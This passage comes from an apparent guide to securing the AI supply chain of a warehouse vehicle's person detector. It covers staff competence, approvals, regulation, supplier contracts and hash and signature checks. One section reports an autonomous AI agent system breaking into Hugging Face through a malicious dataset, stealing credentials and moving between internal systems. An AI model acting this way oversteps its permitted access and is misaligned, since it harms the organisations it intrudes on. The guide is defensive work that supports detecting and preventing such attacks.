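Anyone who can replace the detector's weights can put the same systematic fault into every vehicle at once. The IET recommends considering competence when deciding who may operate, maintain or modify a safety-related system. Only some authorised users should be able to change its settings, and these users should go through stronger identity checks.

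This improves safety because people who haven't shown that they can judge a change can't make one by mistake. It improves security because there are fewer accounts that an attacker could steal to alter a model. ETSI requires separate environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that give people and programs only the permissions they need. In the vehicle example, an attacker who stole the model engineer's password could then spoil an experiment but could not reach the vehicles in service.

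The company can tie access to competence automatically by giving each account the same expiry date as its owner's assessment. If the data custodian's assessment expires on 31 March, their right to add images expires that day too. Otherwise the training records and computer permissions tend to stop matching, since different departments keep them. For example, someone who moves from maintenance to sales may keep the maintenance password for years.

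Strictly locking out staff whose assessments have expired can be dangerous. If the only maintainer on shift is locked out when a bad update reaches the fleet, nobody can restore the known good state. The company needs a qualified deputy and perhaps an emergency login that two people must open together and that permanently records each use. It should review each use the next day, because staff will be tempted to use the login when they are merely late with their paperwork.

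### Why two people should approve a release

Competent staff can still be dishonest, exhausted or under pressure from the sales director. If two people must approve each model, a single mistake, bribe or stolen key is not enough to put it on the vehicles.

The two approvers can still make the same mistake. If both read the same summary, both can miss what it omits. The second may also sign because the first is known to be careful.

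Approval works better when the two approvers check different things. One could check that the file's hash matches that of the file the testers examined, and that every component in it is on the approved list. The other, with a background in functional safety, could check that the tests cover the warehouse conditions in the hazard analysis. Neither should have trained the model. Each needs a personal key, because with a shared login one person can approve twice.

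The second signature will delay urgent fixes. A known danger may then remain for longer, but the vehicles can usually run more slowly or stop while the company finds a second approver.

### What the standard and the law require

The first principle of ETSI's EN 304 223, the baseline standard for securing AI, covers awareness. Organisations that follow the standard must include AI security in their cyber security training, keep that content up to date and tailor it to people's roles. They must also require all staff to stay aware of the latest AI-related threats, and train developers in secure coding and system design for AI. The standard recommends bulletins and newsletters for sharing news of threats. The Australian Signals Directorate, the agency behind the eight-country guidance on AI supply chains, similarly advises organisations to educate everyone who develops, deploys, uses or maintains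 AI.

Principle 1 does not require organisations to check whether staff can do their jobs after training. A vehicle maker could give its data custodian an excellent course on poisoned images, meet the principle in full, and still not know whether the custodian would spot a suspicious delivery of images. IEC 61508 does require such a check, because staff must be assessed for their specific duties.

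Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, originally obliged companies that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", broadly the skills people need to make informed decisions about using AI. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Companies must still consider people's experience and the context of use, but under the new text they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

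Legislators justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. That is understandable for an office where staff use AI to draft letters, but the change makes Article 4 a poor guide for a company whose staff judge whether a vehicle can recognise a person.

Article 4 may not cover the detector, because the European Union also moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a handful of provisions apply to high-risk AI, and Article 4 is not one of them. A detector that serves as a safety component is high-risk if the machine needs an assessment by an outside body before sale, so Article 4 does not apply to it. If no outside assessment is needed, Article 4 still applies. Oddly, this means the literacy duty does not apply to the more heavily regulated machine. The Commission has to bring several of the Act's requirements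 for high-risk AI into machinery law by August 2028, but Article 4 is not among them. The maker will probably still have duties under Article 4 for other AI, such as a tool that suggests image labels.

### Whether training changes what people do

The best evidence on security training concerns phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Phishing matters to the supply chain because attackers can use a stolen password to reach a model or a training server. The evidence also shows that completing a course can be a poor predictor of how people behave.

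*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital group. More than 19,500 employees received simulated phishing emails about once a month in 2023, with ten different emails in all. The organisation assigned each employee at random to one of five groups. People in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page, while those who clicked in the other four groups saw training material. The training was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or specific to the email that had fooled them.

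Phishing training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. Some emails fooled 1 or 2 per cent of recipients and others more than 30 per cent, so the choice of email mattered far more than the training. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them.

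The one encouraging result was that people who finished the interactive exercises were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email. Ho and colleagues caution that this may be a selection effect, since employees who finish an exercise may be more careful to begin with. People who completed more of the static pages were, if anything, more likely to fail afterwards.

An earlier trial had worse results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a failed test did not make people more resilient and could make them more susceptible. However, it also found that employees were good at reporting suspicious emails. Their reports exposed new campaigns quickly, the workload was acceptable, and people kept reporting over long periods.

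Other studies found more benefit from training. In the research that Ho and colleagues review, people usually score higher on security quizzes after a course, and a study of 7,089 Korean organisations found fewer incidents where staff spent more time on training. The Korean result is a correlation, and well-run organisations may do more of everything, including training. The gains in quiz scores also fade. In several studies they had vanished after four or five months, and in one they lasted only a month.

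Training may well work better for a data custodian checking a model than for a nurse opening email between patients, because the custodian has a written procedure, time set aside and a reason to be suspicious, all of which the nurse lacks. Even so, the vehicle's maker should not accept a completed course or a good quiz score as proof of ability. A custodian who knows that images can be poisoned is aware of the risk, but demonstrates ability by, for example, finding the 300 images with no recorded source in a delivery of 20,000.

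The trials also support measures that don't rely on staff being alert. HSE suggests that companies consider relying less on competence for activities that affect safety. A maintenance tool that rejects every file without a valid signature will be more effective than a yearly reminder to check signatures. Where staff do have to notice something odd, the company should make it easy to report. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends clear channels for reporting supply chain concerns, and the results on email reporting suggest that staff would use them.

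### How developers choose pre-trained models

The evidence on people who choose models is weaker, because it comes mostly from interviews and surveys. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 developers who build software on pre-trained models, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. Developers were generally aware of possible failures, but their responses varied widely and were often inadequate in the early stages, when they prepared the project and selected a model. They blamed a lack of concrete guidelines, poor documentation and gaps in their own knowledge.

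The study excluded safety-critical work, where engineers already follow stricter procedures, so the vehicle's maker might do better. However, the person who picks the detector may well come from the general software industry and keep its habits. Backdoors are also easiest to avoid when the model is being selected. The maker should write down how to vet a model before anyone starts looking for one, and then test the model engineer on that procedure.

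Developers can also feel safe for the wrong reasons. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. Participants rated how comfortable they would be running four short scripts, including two that differed only in whether a safety setting was on. Visible security features affected how safe they felt. A site that scans its files can give similar reassurance, but the Australian Signals Directorate cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files got past the security checks of popular sharing sites. An assessor could include a malicious file that has passed a scan, to see whether the engineer relies on the scan result alone.

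According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), most models on Hugging Face were still in unsafe file formats in January 2025, and developers were not accepting the conversions proposed by a free, automatic tool. The study recommends loading models in an isolated environment and checking that their publishers are known and trusted. A company can include both steps in its procedure without waiting for publishers to convert their models.

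### Signs that the arrangements are failing

The most common warning sign is a folder of certificates with no record of anyone doing the task, because certificates are easily mistaken for proof of competence. HSE treats them as evidence that can shorten an assessment but cannot replace it. It suggests asking whether the exam came straight after the course, since it may then show only short-term memory, and whether it covered practical work in a similar setting. Suppose the vehicle's model engineer holds a functional safety certificate from a five-day course about chemical plants. An auditor could ask for a record of the engineer predicting the effect of a threshold change on this vehicle. If there is none, the company doesn't know whether the engineer can make that prediction.

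Dependence on one person's knowledge is hard to notice because the work still gets done, often well. Signs of it include releases that wait for one engineer to return from holiday and a second approver who signs within a minute, probably because only the first understands the evidence. This dependence is also a security problem, because nobody else could tell if the expert's account began making strange changes. The simplest check is to have the deputy do the job for a week without the expert's help.

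Reassessments also lapse, usually because the person is plainly experienced and everybody is busy. But HSE notes that people whose work has become second nature can slide into bad habits, or fall behind new technology, without realising it. Rarely used skills need the most attention, and HSE advises refresher training for infrequent, complex or safety-critical tasks, with reassessment where appropriate. A maintainer may load updates every month but restore an old version only once in three years, so a drill is the only realistic way to test whether they can do the restore.

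An assessment can also become outdated before it expires. HSE asks employers to reconsider a person's competence whenever their responsibilities or the context of their work changes. For example, if a model engineer is assessed in March and the maker replaces the detector with a different type of model in June, the engineer's one-year record is still valid but covers work on a detector that is no longer in the vehicle.

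## Choosing suppliers and agreeing terms

The vehicle's maker has ranked its components and found people who can judge them. The maker's buyer must now decide where to get the detector and the training images. This choice largely determines what the engineers can find out later, because a supplier who never agreed to keep a record probably will not have one.

### Building, buying or downloading

The maker could train a detector itself, buy one from a vendor that supports it, or download an open model from a public hub (a website where people share models and datasets).

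| | Train in-house | Buy from a vendor | Download from a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker can see | All of its own images, code and training records | What the vendor discloses, often test results but not the weights or the data | The weights, and whatever the publisher chose to write about them |
| What it can demand | Anything, from its own staff | Whatever the contract gives it, such as fixes and notice of changes | Nothing beyond the licence, which usually excludes liability |
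| What it can verify | It can repeat the training and trace any image | It can test the detector's outputs, and can inspect records if the contract allows | It can run any test on the weights, but cannot confirm what the publisher wrote about the training data |

Training in-house doesn't remove the supply chain. The maker would still use a framework and chips made by others. It would also need far more labelled images than for fine-tuning, so it might depend even more on labelling contractors.

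A vehicle maker gets the most from a vendor by negotiating well. However, the vendor may have downloaded its model from the same hub the maker would have used, in which case it knows no more about the original training images than the maker would. The maker should ask about this before discussing the price.

Nobody at a model hub is obliged to answer the maker's questions, but the maker's security tester can examine the model's weights directly. Many vendors supply a sealed product, which a tester can examine only by feeding it images and looking at the results.

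If the vehicle's maker fine-tunes the detector, it becomes a developer under ETSI's definition, which covers any business that creates or adapts a model. It then has to keep an audit trail of the design and give hashes to anyone who receives the model's files.

### Questions to ask, and what counts as an answer

Under ETSI's EN 304 223, a company that uses an external component must do due diligence and a security risk assessment covering AI-specific risks. If it works with an external provider, it must investigate the provider too, and should ensure that the provider follows the standard.

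The standard leaves the buyer to decide which questions to ask. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, lists what suppliers might reasonably share, including the scope of their testing, gaps in their data and the conditions that make performance worse. The vehicle's buyer could turn these into the following questions.

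| Who | Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model publisher or vendor | Who trained the model, and from which earlier model? | Names, versions and a hash for each file | "It builds on a popular open model" |
| Model publisher or vendor | Which images did it learn from? | Sources, collection dates and known gaps | "Millions of diverse images" |
| Model publisher or vendor | Where does it perform worst? | Miss rates by distance, lighting and posture, with the test method | One accuracy figure |
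| Image seller | Where did this image come from? | A source and date for any image the buyer picks | A statement that the seller holds the rights |
| Image seller | What did you remove? | Each filter rule and the number of images it removed | "We cleaned the data" |
| Labelling contractor | How do you label a half-hidden person? | Written instructions with example pictures | "Our staff are experienced" |
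| Labelling contractor | How often do two labellers disagree? | A rate for each kind of picture, and the name of whoever settles disputes | An overall quality score |
| Labelling contractor | Who can change a label after approval? | A short list of personal accounts and a log of changes | "Only our team" |
| Hub | How would we learn of a break-in or a changed file? | A public place for security notices and a version history | "We take security seriously" |

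Overall scores are inadequate because they can hide errors in the cases that matter. Suppose one person in twenty in the images is crouching. If the labellers miss 30 per cent of crouching people and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, they miss only about 2 per cent overall, but the detector will learn from images in which 30 per cent of crouching people count as background.

Suppliers also answer with certificates. An information security management certificate may be genuine, but it covers how the company protects its information, not whether its labels are right. The buyer can test most answers by picking records at random and asking the supplier to trace them. A supplier who can trace any image will do so within a day or two, but others will often offer a different image instead.

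The publisher of an open model may never reply to the buyer's questions, so the buyer looks for answers in the model card and any published paper, and records any it cannot find as unknown.

### Using a component with poor documentation

EN 304 223 allows a company to use a model or component that is not well documented or secured only if it can justify the decision in writing, carries out a risk assessment and puts mitigating controls in place. The company must also share the documentation with end-users in an accessible form.

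In the justification for the pre-trained detector, the maker might name the three models that its engineers compared and explain that the two with better documentation missed too many people at warehouse distances. The risk assessment would come from the hazard analysis, in which a hidden backdoor keeps the vehicle driving at full speed towards a worker. The controls would include the maker's tests and the laser scanner. The record should include the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within the scanner's range, and the maker could limit the vehicle to that speed until testing is complete.

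The standard is weak on what counts as a justification. ETSI gives the lack of any other supplier as an example but sets no minimum, so a reason such as "it was free" might satisfy the wording. The maker can set a stricter rule, for instance that the buyer writes the justification and the safety engineer can reject it.

The record could help an attacker, so sharing it with end-users needs some care. The warehouse needs to know that nobody can account for the original training images and why the speed limit exists, but it doesn't need a list of the patterns the security tester has not yet tried.

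### How safety engineers divide work between companies

Safety engineers have long had to rely on parts whose design they can't see. IEC 61508 requires a safety manual for any element whose maker claims it complies with the standard. The manual gives the system's builder the information needed to use the element safely. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the builder typically doesn't know the element's design in detail, and so relies on the manufacturer for failure data and other information that is complete and suited to the intended use.

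The vehicle's scanner should come with a safety manual, which would normally give the scanner's response time, the distance at which it reliably detects dark clothing, and the conditions that degrade its performance, such as dust. A model card gives some of the same information for a detector, but its publisher makes no claim of compliance and has usually not considered the detector's use with a vehicle's brakes. After fine-tuning the detector, the vehicle maker has to write the equivalent of a safety manual itself, from its own tests.

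In the car industry, ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) requires customer and supplier to sign a development interface agreement when they share a project. The clause on interfaces within distributed developments says the agreement must name a safety manager on each side, assign each activity to the customer or the supplier, and list the documents they will exchange. Signing it doesn't show that the supplier can do its share. Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018) discuss the agreement together with assessments of the supplier's safety work.

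ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, calls for a similar cybersecurity interface agreement. The German car industry association VDA has set out which documents the customer and supplier exchange. The supplier delivers only a short version of its cybersecurity case, with evidence that it has taken the measures the customer required and its reasons for judging the remaining risk reasonable. The customer can read the full version at the supplier's premises. This is a useful compromise for AI suppliers, who often refuse to send out details of their data.

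ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach to AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset as an engineered product with its own life cycle, from written requirements through collection and checking to maintenance. An interface agreement can then divide that work between the two companies as well. Otherwise, they might agree in detail on the finished detector but never settle who decides what counts as a person in a picture.

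The car standards don't bind the maker of a warehouse vehicle, but the maker can still use them. For its images, the maker could specify what they must show, such as people crouching and people in dark coats. The seller would collect the images, the contractor would label them, and the maker's data custodian would check a sample before accepting the delivery. The maker can't reach such an agreement with the hobbyist or university that published the pre-trained model, so for that component it has to do the supplier's work as well as its own.

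### Contract terms that matter most

The contract should require the supplier to hand over provenance records with the goods, because a supplier that goes out of business may be unable to produce them later. ETSI requires developers who use public data to document its source and how they obtained it. It also recommends recording the date, so they can later tell whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data. The vehicle's buyer needs the same details for every purchased image, along with the name of the labelling contractor, and the seller must obtain matching promises from that contractor.

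Suppliers are most likely to narrow the term that requires notice before any change. The Public Buyers Community's (2025) model clauses for public bodies buying high-risk AI define a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change after delivery that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the vehicle's maker used that definition to trigger notice, the supplier would have to judge whether a change mattered without knowing the vehicle's stopping distance. A safer clause would require notice of every change to the weights, the data, the labelling instructions or the contractor, and would keep the old version available while the maker tests the new one. ETSI also suggests that developers offer early access to a changed model.

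Suppliers have to report incidents without being asked, because a buyer can't ask about a break-in it hasn't heard of. Schnurr proposes that they also report serious incidents, such as altered labels, discovered at other customers using the same component. The contract could require the supplier to send a first notice within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, stating only what it knows so far, and to explain the cause later. The maker has a similar duty to its own customers, since ETSI wants developers to support end-users during and after a security incident and to agree the process in contracts.

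Audit rights let the maker check the supplier's answers after signing. The right to trace randomly chosen images is easy for the supplier to grant, and the results are hard to fake. Where records are too sensitive to show a customer, Schnurr suggests that an independent third party could check them and report the result.

The support period should match the working life of the vehicle. If vehicles stay in service for twelve years and the vendor fixes faults for three, the maker needs a plan for the other nine, such as a right to retrain the model without the vendor. Contracts should also let the maker suspend or terminate them. With a right to suspend, the maker could stop accepting images while the seller investigates a complaint. *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, includes clauses on suspension, termination and the provider's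 own suppliers. Its wording predates the 2026 changes to the AI Act, so a lawyer should update it.

### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

European law already requires some of these agreements. Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*), the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies a component for it must make a written agreement. It has to specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. In July 2026 the European Union added AI models by name to the supplies this duty covers and made breaches punishable by fines.

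Suppliers who make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The supplier of an open model that only finds people and objects in pictures therefore appears to be exempt. Although the exemption mentions only components, and the amended duty lists models separately, there would be no reason to exclude general-purpose models unless other models counted as components. Being free to download is not enough, since many free models have licences that restrict their use and so may not count as open source.

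Article 25(4) does not apply to the vehicle's maker. The duty arises only if the detector is high-risk, and in that case the change that took machinery out of the literacy duty removes this one too. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI affected. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, Article 25 is not among the requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law.

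The article can still help the vehicle maker indirectly. Medical devices remain under the Act's fuller regime, and the high-risk rules will apply to them from August 2028. A vendor that sells the same detector to a maker of medical devices will need a written agreement with that customer, and the vehicle maker can ask for the same one.

Lawyers haven't settled how the duty works in a long supply chain. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires an agreement with each supplier, including some that the provider can't identify. Schnurr proposes that each company should instead deal with its direct suppliers, who collect the necessary information from theirs. This is practical, but information can get lost at each link, so the vehicle's buyer should also ask for the right to question the labelling contractor directly.

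Schnurr also proposes that suppliers should be able to avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses of their products. This would lighten suppliers' obligations, and the paper belongs to a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, though Schnurr takes sole responsibility for it. Whatever the legal outcome, a buyer who finds "not for safety-related use" in a model's terms should not expect help from the supplier when something goes wrong.

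### The distributor is a supplier too

A hub can affect a model it didn't train, because it stores the file and controls the accounts that can replace that file. In July 2026 someone broke into Hugging Face, which is probably the first place the vehicle's engineers would look for a detector.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out an entire intrusion into the company's systems. It got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a computer used for processing datasets. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. OpenAI (2026) later linked the incident to an evaluation of its own models.

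Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications it hosts for users). It also verified that its container images and published packages were clean. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

Its assessment of customer data was still under way at that point. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports the later finding that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says that the company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected parts of it, including the length of the campaign. A company that read only the first notice would not have learned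 that the intruder had accessed customer datasets.

The vehicle's maker would have had no reason to think its detector had changed, but "no evidence of tampering" is a weaker statement than "verified clean", which Hugging Face used only for its own software. The maker can do much of the verification itself by comparing the file's hash with one it recorded when it first approved the model, or one it gets from the publisher outside the hub. A hash shown beside the file on the hub is less useful, because an intruder who could replace the file might also be able to replace the hash.

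A maker that treats the hub as a supplier can, at little expense, list it in the inventory, store its own copy of the approved model, and assign someone to read the hub's security notices. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly, but it would struggle to reach an engineer who had downloaded a model without an account.

### When a supplier will not negotiate

A company of twenty people cannot make a large AI firm accept an audit clause, and may not even get a reply. Article 25 might not change this even for the companies it covers. Schnurr argues that suppliers should be free to decline requests that go beyond what compliance requires, because answering every customer would be expensive and would delay answers to legitimate requests.

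The objection matters most for AI that runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can replace the model at any time. The vehicle's maker should keep any such service out of its safety functions unless the supplier fixes the version. The objection matters much less for a detector that runs on the vehicle from a downloaded file, because the file stays the same until the maker replaces it. The image seller may be a small company that wants the order enough to accept the maker's terms.

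Small buyers can also avoid drafting terms from scratch. According to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, the European Union's model clauses are non-binding and come in versions for high-risk and other AI. They were written for public bodies, but a private company can adapt them, and a seller may accept a published template more readily than terms written by an unfamiliar buyer. Short questions about a particular hazard also tend to work better than a 200-line questionnaire. Several vehicle makers could share the cost of one independent audit through their trade association.

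When a supplier refuses, the maker should sometimes buy elsewhere, especially for the maintenance tool, which the engineers ranked highest. If its vendor won't explain how the tool checks the files it loads, the maker should not accept a written justification in place of an answer.

### Choosing the vehicle's model and images

Suppose a vendor offers the maker a finished person detector with five years of support and notice of every change. The detector comes as a sealed file, and the vendor won't describe the training data. The public model has no support, and its training data are also unknown, but the maker can fine-tune it on warehouse pictures and give its weights to the security tester.

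The maker chooses the public model. The vendor's support would be useful, but the maker would depend on the vendor to correct every weakness that the maker's tests found. The maker would probably have chosen the vendor's model if the vendor had named its data sources and supplied something like a safety manual, with miss rates at each distance. The maker must now produce the written justification, risk assessment and controls that ETSI requires for the public model, and budget for the support that the vendor would have provided.

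One seller offers 20,000 images but won't name its labelling contractor. Another charges 40 per cent more, but names its contractor and lets the buyer choose 200 images to trace. The buyer picks the second seller, which produces full records for 194 of the 200. The other six came from a broker and have no collection date. If the sample is typical, about 600 images in the full set also lack a collection date.

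The buyer asks the seller to identify everything that came from the broker and replace it before delivery. The seller agrees, but needs another three weeks to photograph replacements. The buyer also adds a clause requiring the seller to give notice before using a new broker or labelling contractor.

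## Checking components when they arrive

The vehicle's maker has chosen a public pre-trained model and ordered 20,000 labelled images. Both will arrive as files, along with the software framework, its libraries and the camera's drivers. Some types of file can run code as soon as they're opened, so the maker needs a fixed routine for handling unchecked files.

### The order of the checks

The routine starts with checks that don't open the file, such as comparing its hash. A malicious file could steal the security tester's passwords when the model is loaded, so comparing the hash afterwards would be too late.

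| Step | What staff do with the pre-trained model | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | The data custodian downloads it to a computer with no connection to the training store, the build servers or the maintenance network | Someone has already loaded it on a work laptop, which now needs checking too |
| 2. Identify the publisher | The custodian follows a link from the publisher's own website and notes the account name | The account isn't the one the publisher links to |
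| 3. Verify hash and signature | The custodian compares both with values obtained elsewhere | Either one fails to match, or an unexpected person signed |
| 4. Check the file format | The security tester confirms that the weights file cannot run code, and reads every script that came with it | A script has no clear purpose |
| 5. Scan | The tester runs at least two scanners | An alert, or an error that ends the scan early |
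| 6. Load in isolation | The tester loads the model on a disposable computer with no passwords on it | Loading starts another program or opens a network connection |
| 7. Admit | The custodian copies the file to an internal store, from which all builds draw | Any earlier step has no recorded result |

The purchased images go through the same steps because image sets often come with a script for unpacking them. The break-in at Hugging Face began with a dataset that ran code on the company's computers.

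### Identifying the publisher

In May 2026 an attacker published a fake copy of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied the real model's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows computers the script fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

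The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository (a folder of files published on the hub), 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns.

An engineer who searched the hub and took the most popular result could have installed the malware. Popularity over several years is somewhat better evidence of safety, since more people have had time to find faults, but a count that rises within a day is no evidence at all. The vehicle's custodian should therefore find the model through the publisher's own website or published paper, and write down the account name before downloading anything.

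### Hashes and signatures, step by step

ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) sets out the usual way to protect data with hashes and signatures. For the vehicle's images, it would work like this:

1. The seller computes a hash of every image and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The seller signs the list with a private key that nobody else holds.
3. The seller sends the images, the list and the signature.
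4. The custodian checks the signature with the seller's public key. This check fails if anyone has altered the list.
5. The custodian computes a hash of every image that arrived and compares it with the list. This check fails if anyone has altered an image.

If the list of hashes is unsigned, an attacker who replaced an image could also replace its hash, as with a hash shown on a hub. An attacker could replace the public key in the same way, so it should reach the maker by a different route, for example in the contract.

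The publisher of the pre-trained model may neither sign it nor publish its hash outside the hub. The maker can then only hash its copy on arrival, which will reveal any later changes but not earlier ones.

Signatures also become less secure over time as methods of breaking them improve. ETSI advises choosing algorithms according to how long the protection has to last. A vehicle in service for twelve years needs signatures that stay secure for longer than those on a phone app.

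A valid signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key. Google (2023) argued correctly that a model changed after signing would fail verification, but its claim that any other tampered model would lead back to the person responsible is optimistic, since the trail may end at an account the attacker opened a few days earlier.

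### Hash trees

The signature in the steps above covers the whole list, so the custodian needs all 20,000 hashes to check a single image. ETSI recommends hash trees for large collections, since they reduce storage and computation. A hash tree combines the hashes in pairs until one, the root, is left, and the owner signs only the root.

Suppose that the pre-trained model comes in eight parts, A to H.

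| Level | Hashes | How the publisher makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | Hashes each part |
| Pairs | AB, CD, EF, GH | Joins two neighbouring hashes and hashes the result |
| Halves | ABCD, EFGH | Does the same with the pairs |
| Root | ABCDEFGH | Does the same with the halves, then signs this hash |

An engineer who has only part C needs three other hashes to check it, D, AB and EFGH, along with the signed root.

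1. The engineer hashes part C.
2. Joining that hash with D and hashing the result gives CD.
3. Joining AB with CD and hashing the result gives ABCD.
4. Joining ABCD with EFGH and hashing the result gives the root.
5. The engineer compares this root with the signed one and checks the signature.

If anyone has altered part C, the hash in the first step will be different, and so will every hash above it. An attacker could avoid detection only by finding a different file with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function such as SHA-256. The three extra hashes don't need their own signatures, because a false one would also produce the wrong root.

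Doubling the number of parts adds one hash to the check. The custodian would need at most 15 extra hashes to check any one of 20,000 images. With SHA-256, these take up 480 bytes, while the full list of hashes takes up 640,000.

A vehicle maker can easily store 640,000 bytes, so a plain signed list would be enough for its images. The tree is more useful to an outside auditor, who can confirm that one disputed image belongs to the signed set without receiving the other 19,999. It also suits an onboard computer that checks each part of the model while reading it from storage.

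### The OpenSSF scheme and who uses it

A model usually arrives as a folder that holds the weights, a configuration file and sometimes code. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a common format for signing such folders, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). A program lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list. The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

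Publishers can sign a model with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to a login, such as an email account, so that the signer has no long-term key to protect. With Sigstore, the person who verifies the model has to state which identity they expect. The vehicle's custodian must get that identity from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who controls the page could list their own account there, and their signature would be valid for it.

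Some hubs have adopted the scheme. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said in July on the foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), that Kaggle, a data science site with its own model hub, creates a signature when somebody uploads a model.

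The evidence on how many Hugging Face models are signed is old. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2023 study that found a low signing rate. Few people who download models seem to check signatures either. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that publishers sign their models, but enforcing the check on download is still manual. Maruseac hopes frameworks such as PyTorch will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails the check. Until then, the vehicle's maker has to build the check into its own scripts.

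### Models that someone has converted

Engineers often convert a model before using it. For example, they may quantise it, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a small computer. Hubs hold many ready-converted copies, one of which might suit the vehicle's onboard computer, but the original publisher's signature doesn't cover these copies. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every transformation of a model requires a new hash and signature.

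The person who converted the model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature only proves who made the copy. A dishonest converter can sign a copy that contains a backdoor. To show that the copy matches the original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get a file with the same hash.

Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. None recorded enough about the conversion to pass their test, which requires a record of the software environment. They tried to repeat the conversions from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, but could not reproduce any of the main files from the published details alone. After they supplied two missing details, including a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of eight files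 came out identical on one common type of processor.

Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. The vehicle's maker can avoid it by doing its own conversion from the copy of the model it has checked. It should record the tool's version, the settings and the computer used, then sign the converted model.

### Protecting the path from raw images to test results

The maker also creates a new model when it fine-tunes the detector, and a customer or assessor may later ask how it did so. ETSI's 2021 report lists the minimum a company should protect with hashes and signatures to preserve the integrity of the whole data supply chain.

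| Stage | What to protect | On the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Raw data | Every image as the seller delivered it |
| Preprocessing | Exact details of the techniques | The rules for cropping, brightening and discarding pictures |
| Training | The model's architecture, the algorithm and its settings, random seeds, and the first and last weights | The pre-trained model, the fine-tuning script and the finished detector |
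| Testing | Output | The detector's answer for every test image |

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate its "random" choices, such as the order of the images. Companies can also protect the checkpoints they save during training from tampering by insiders. On the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint from which training then restarted.

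These hashes and signatures show that nobody has edited the records since they were signed, but not that the finished weights came from those images. A dishonest engineer could train the detector on a different set and then sign a record of the approved one. The only way to rule this out is to retrain the model from the same starting weights, with the same images, settings and seed, and check whether the result is the same. According to ETSI, verifying the complete chain amounts to repeating the whole machine learning process.

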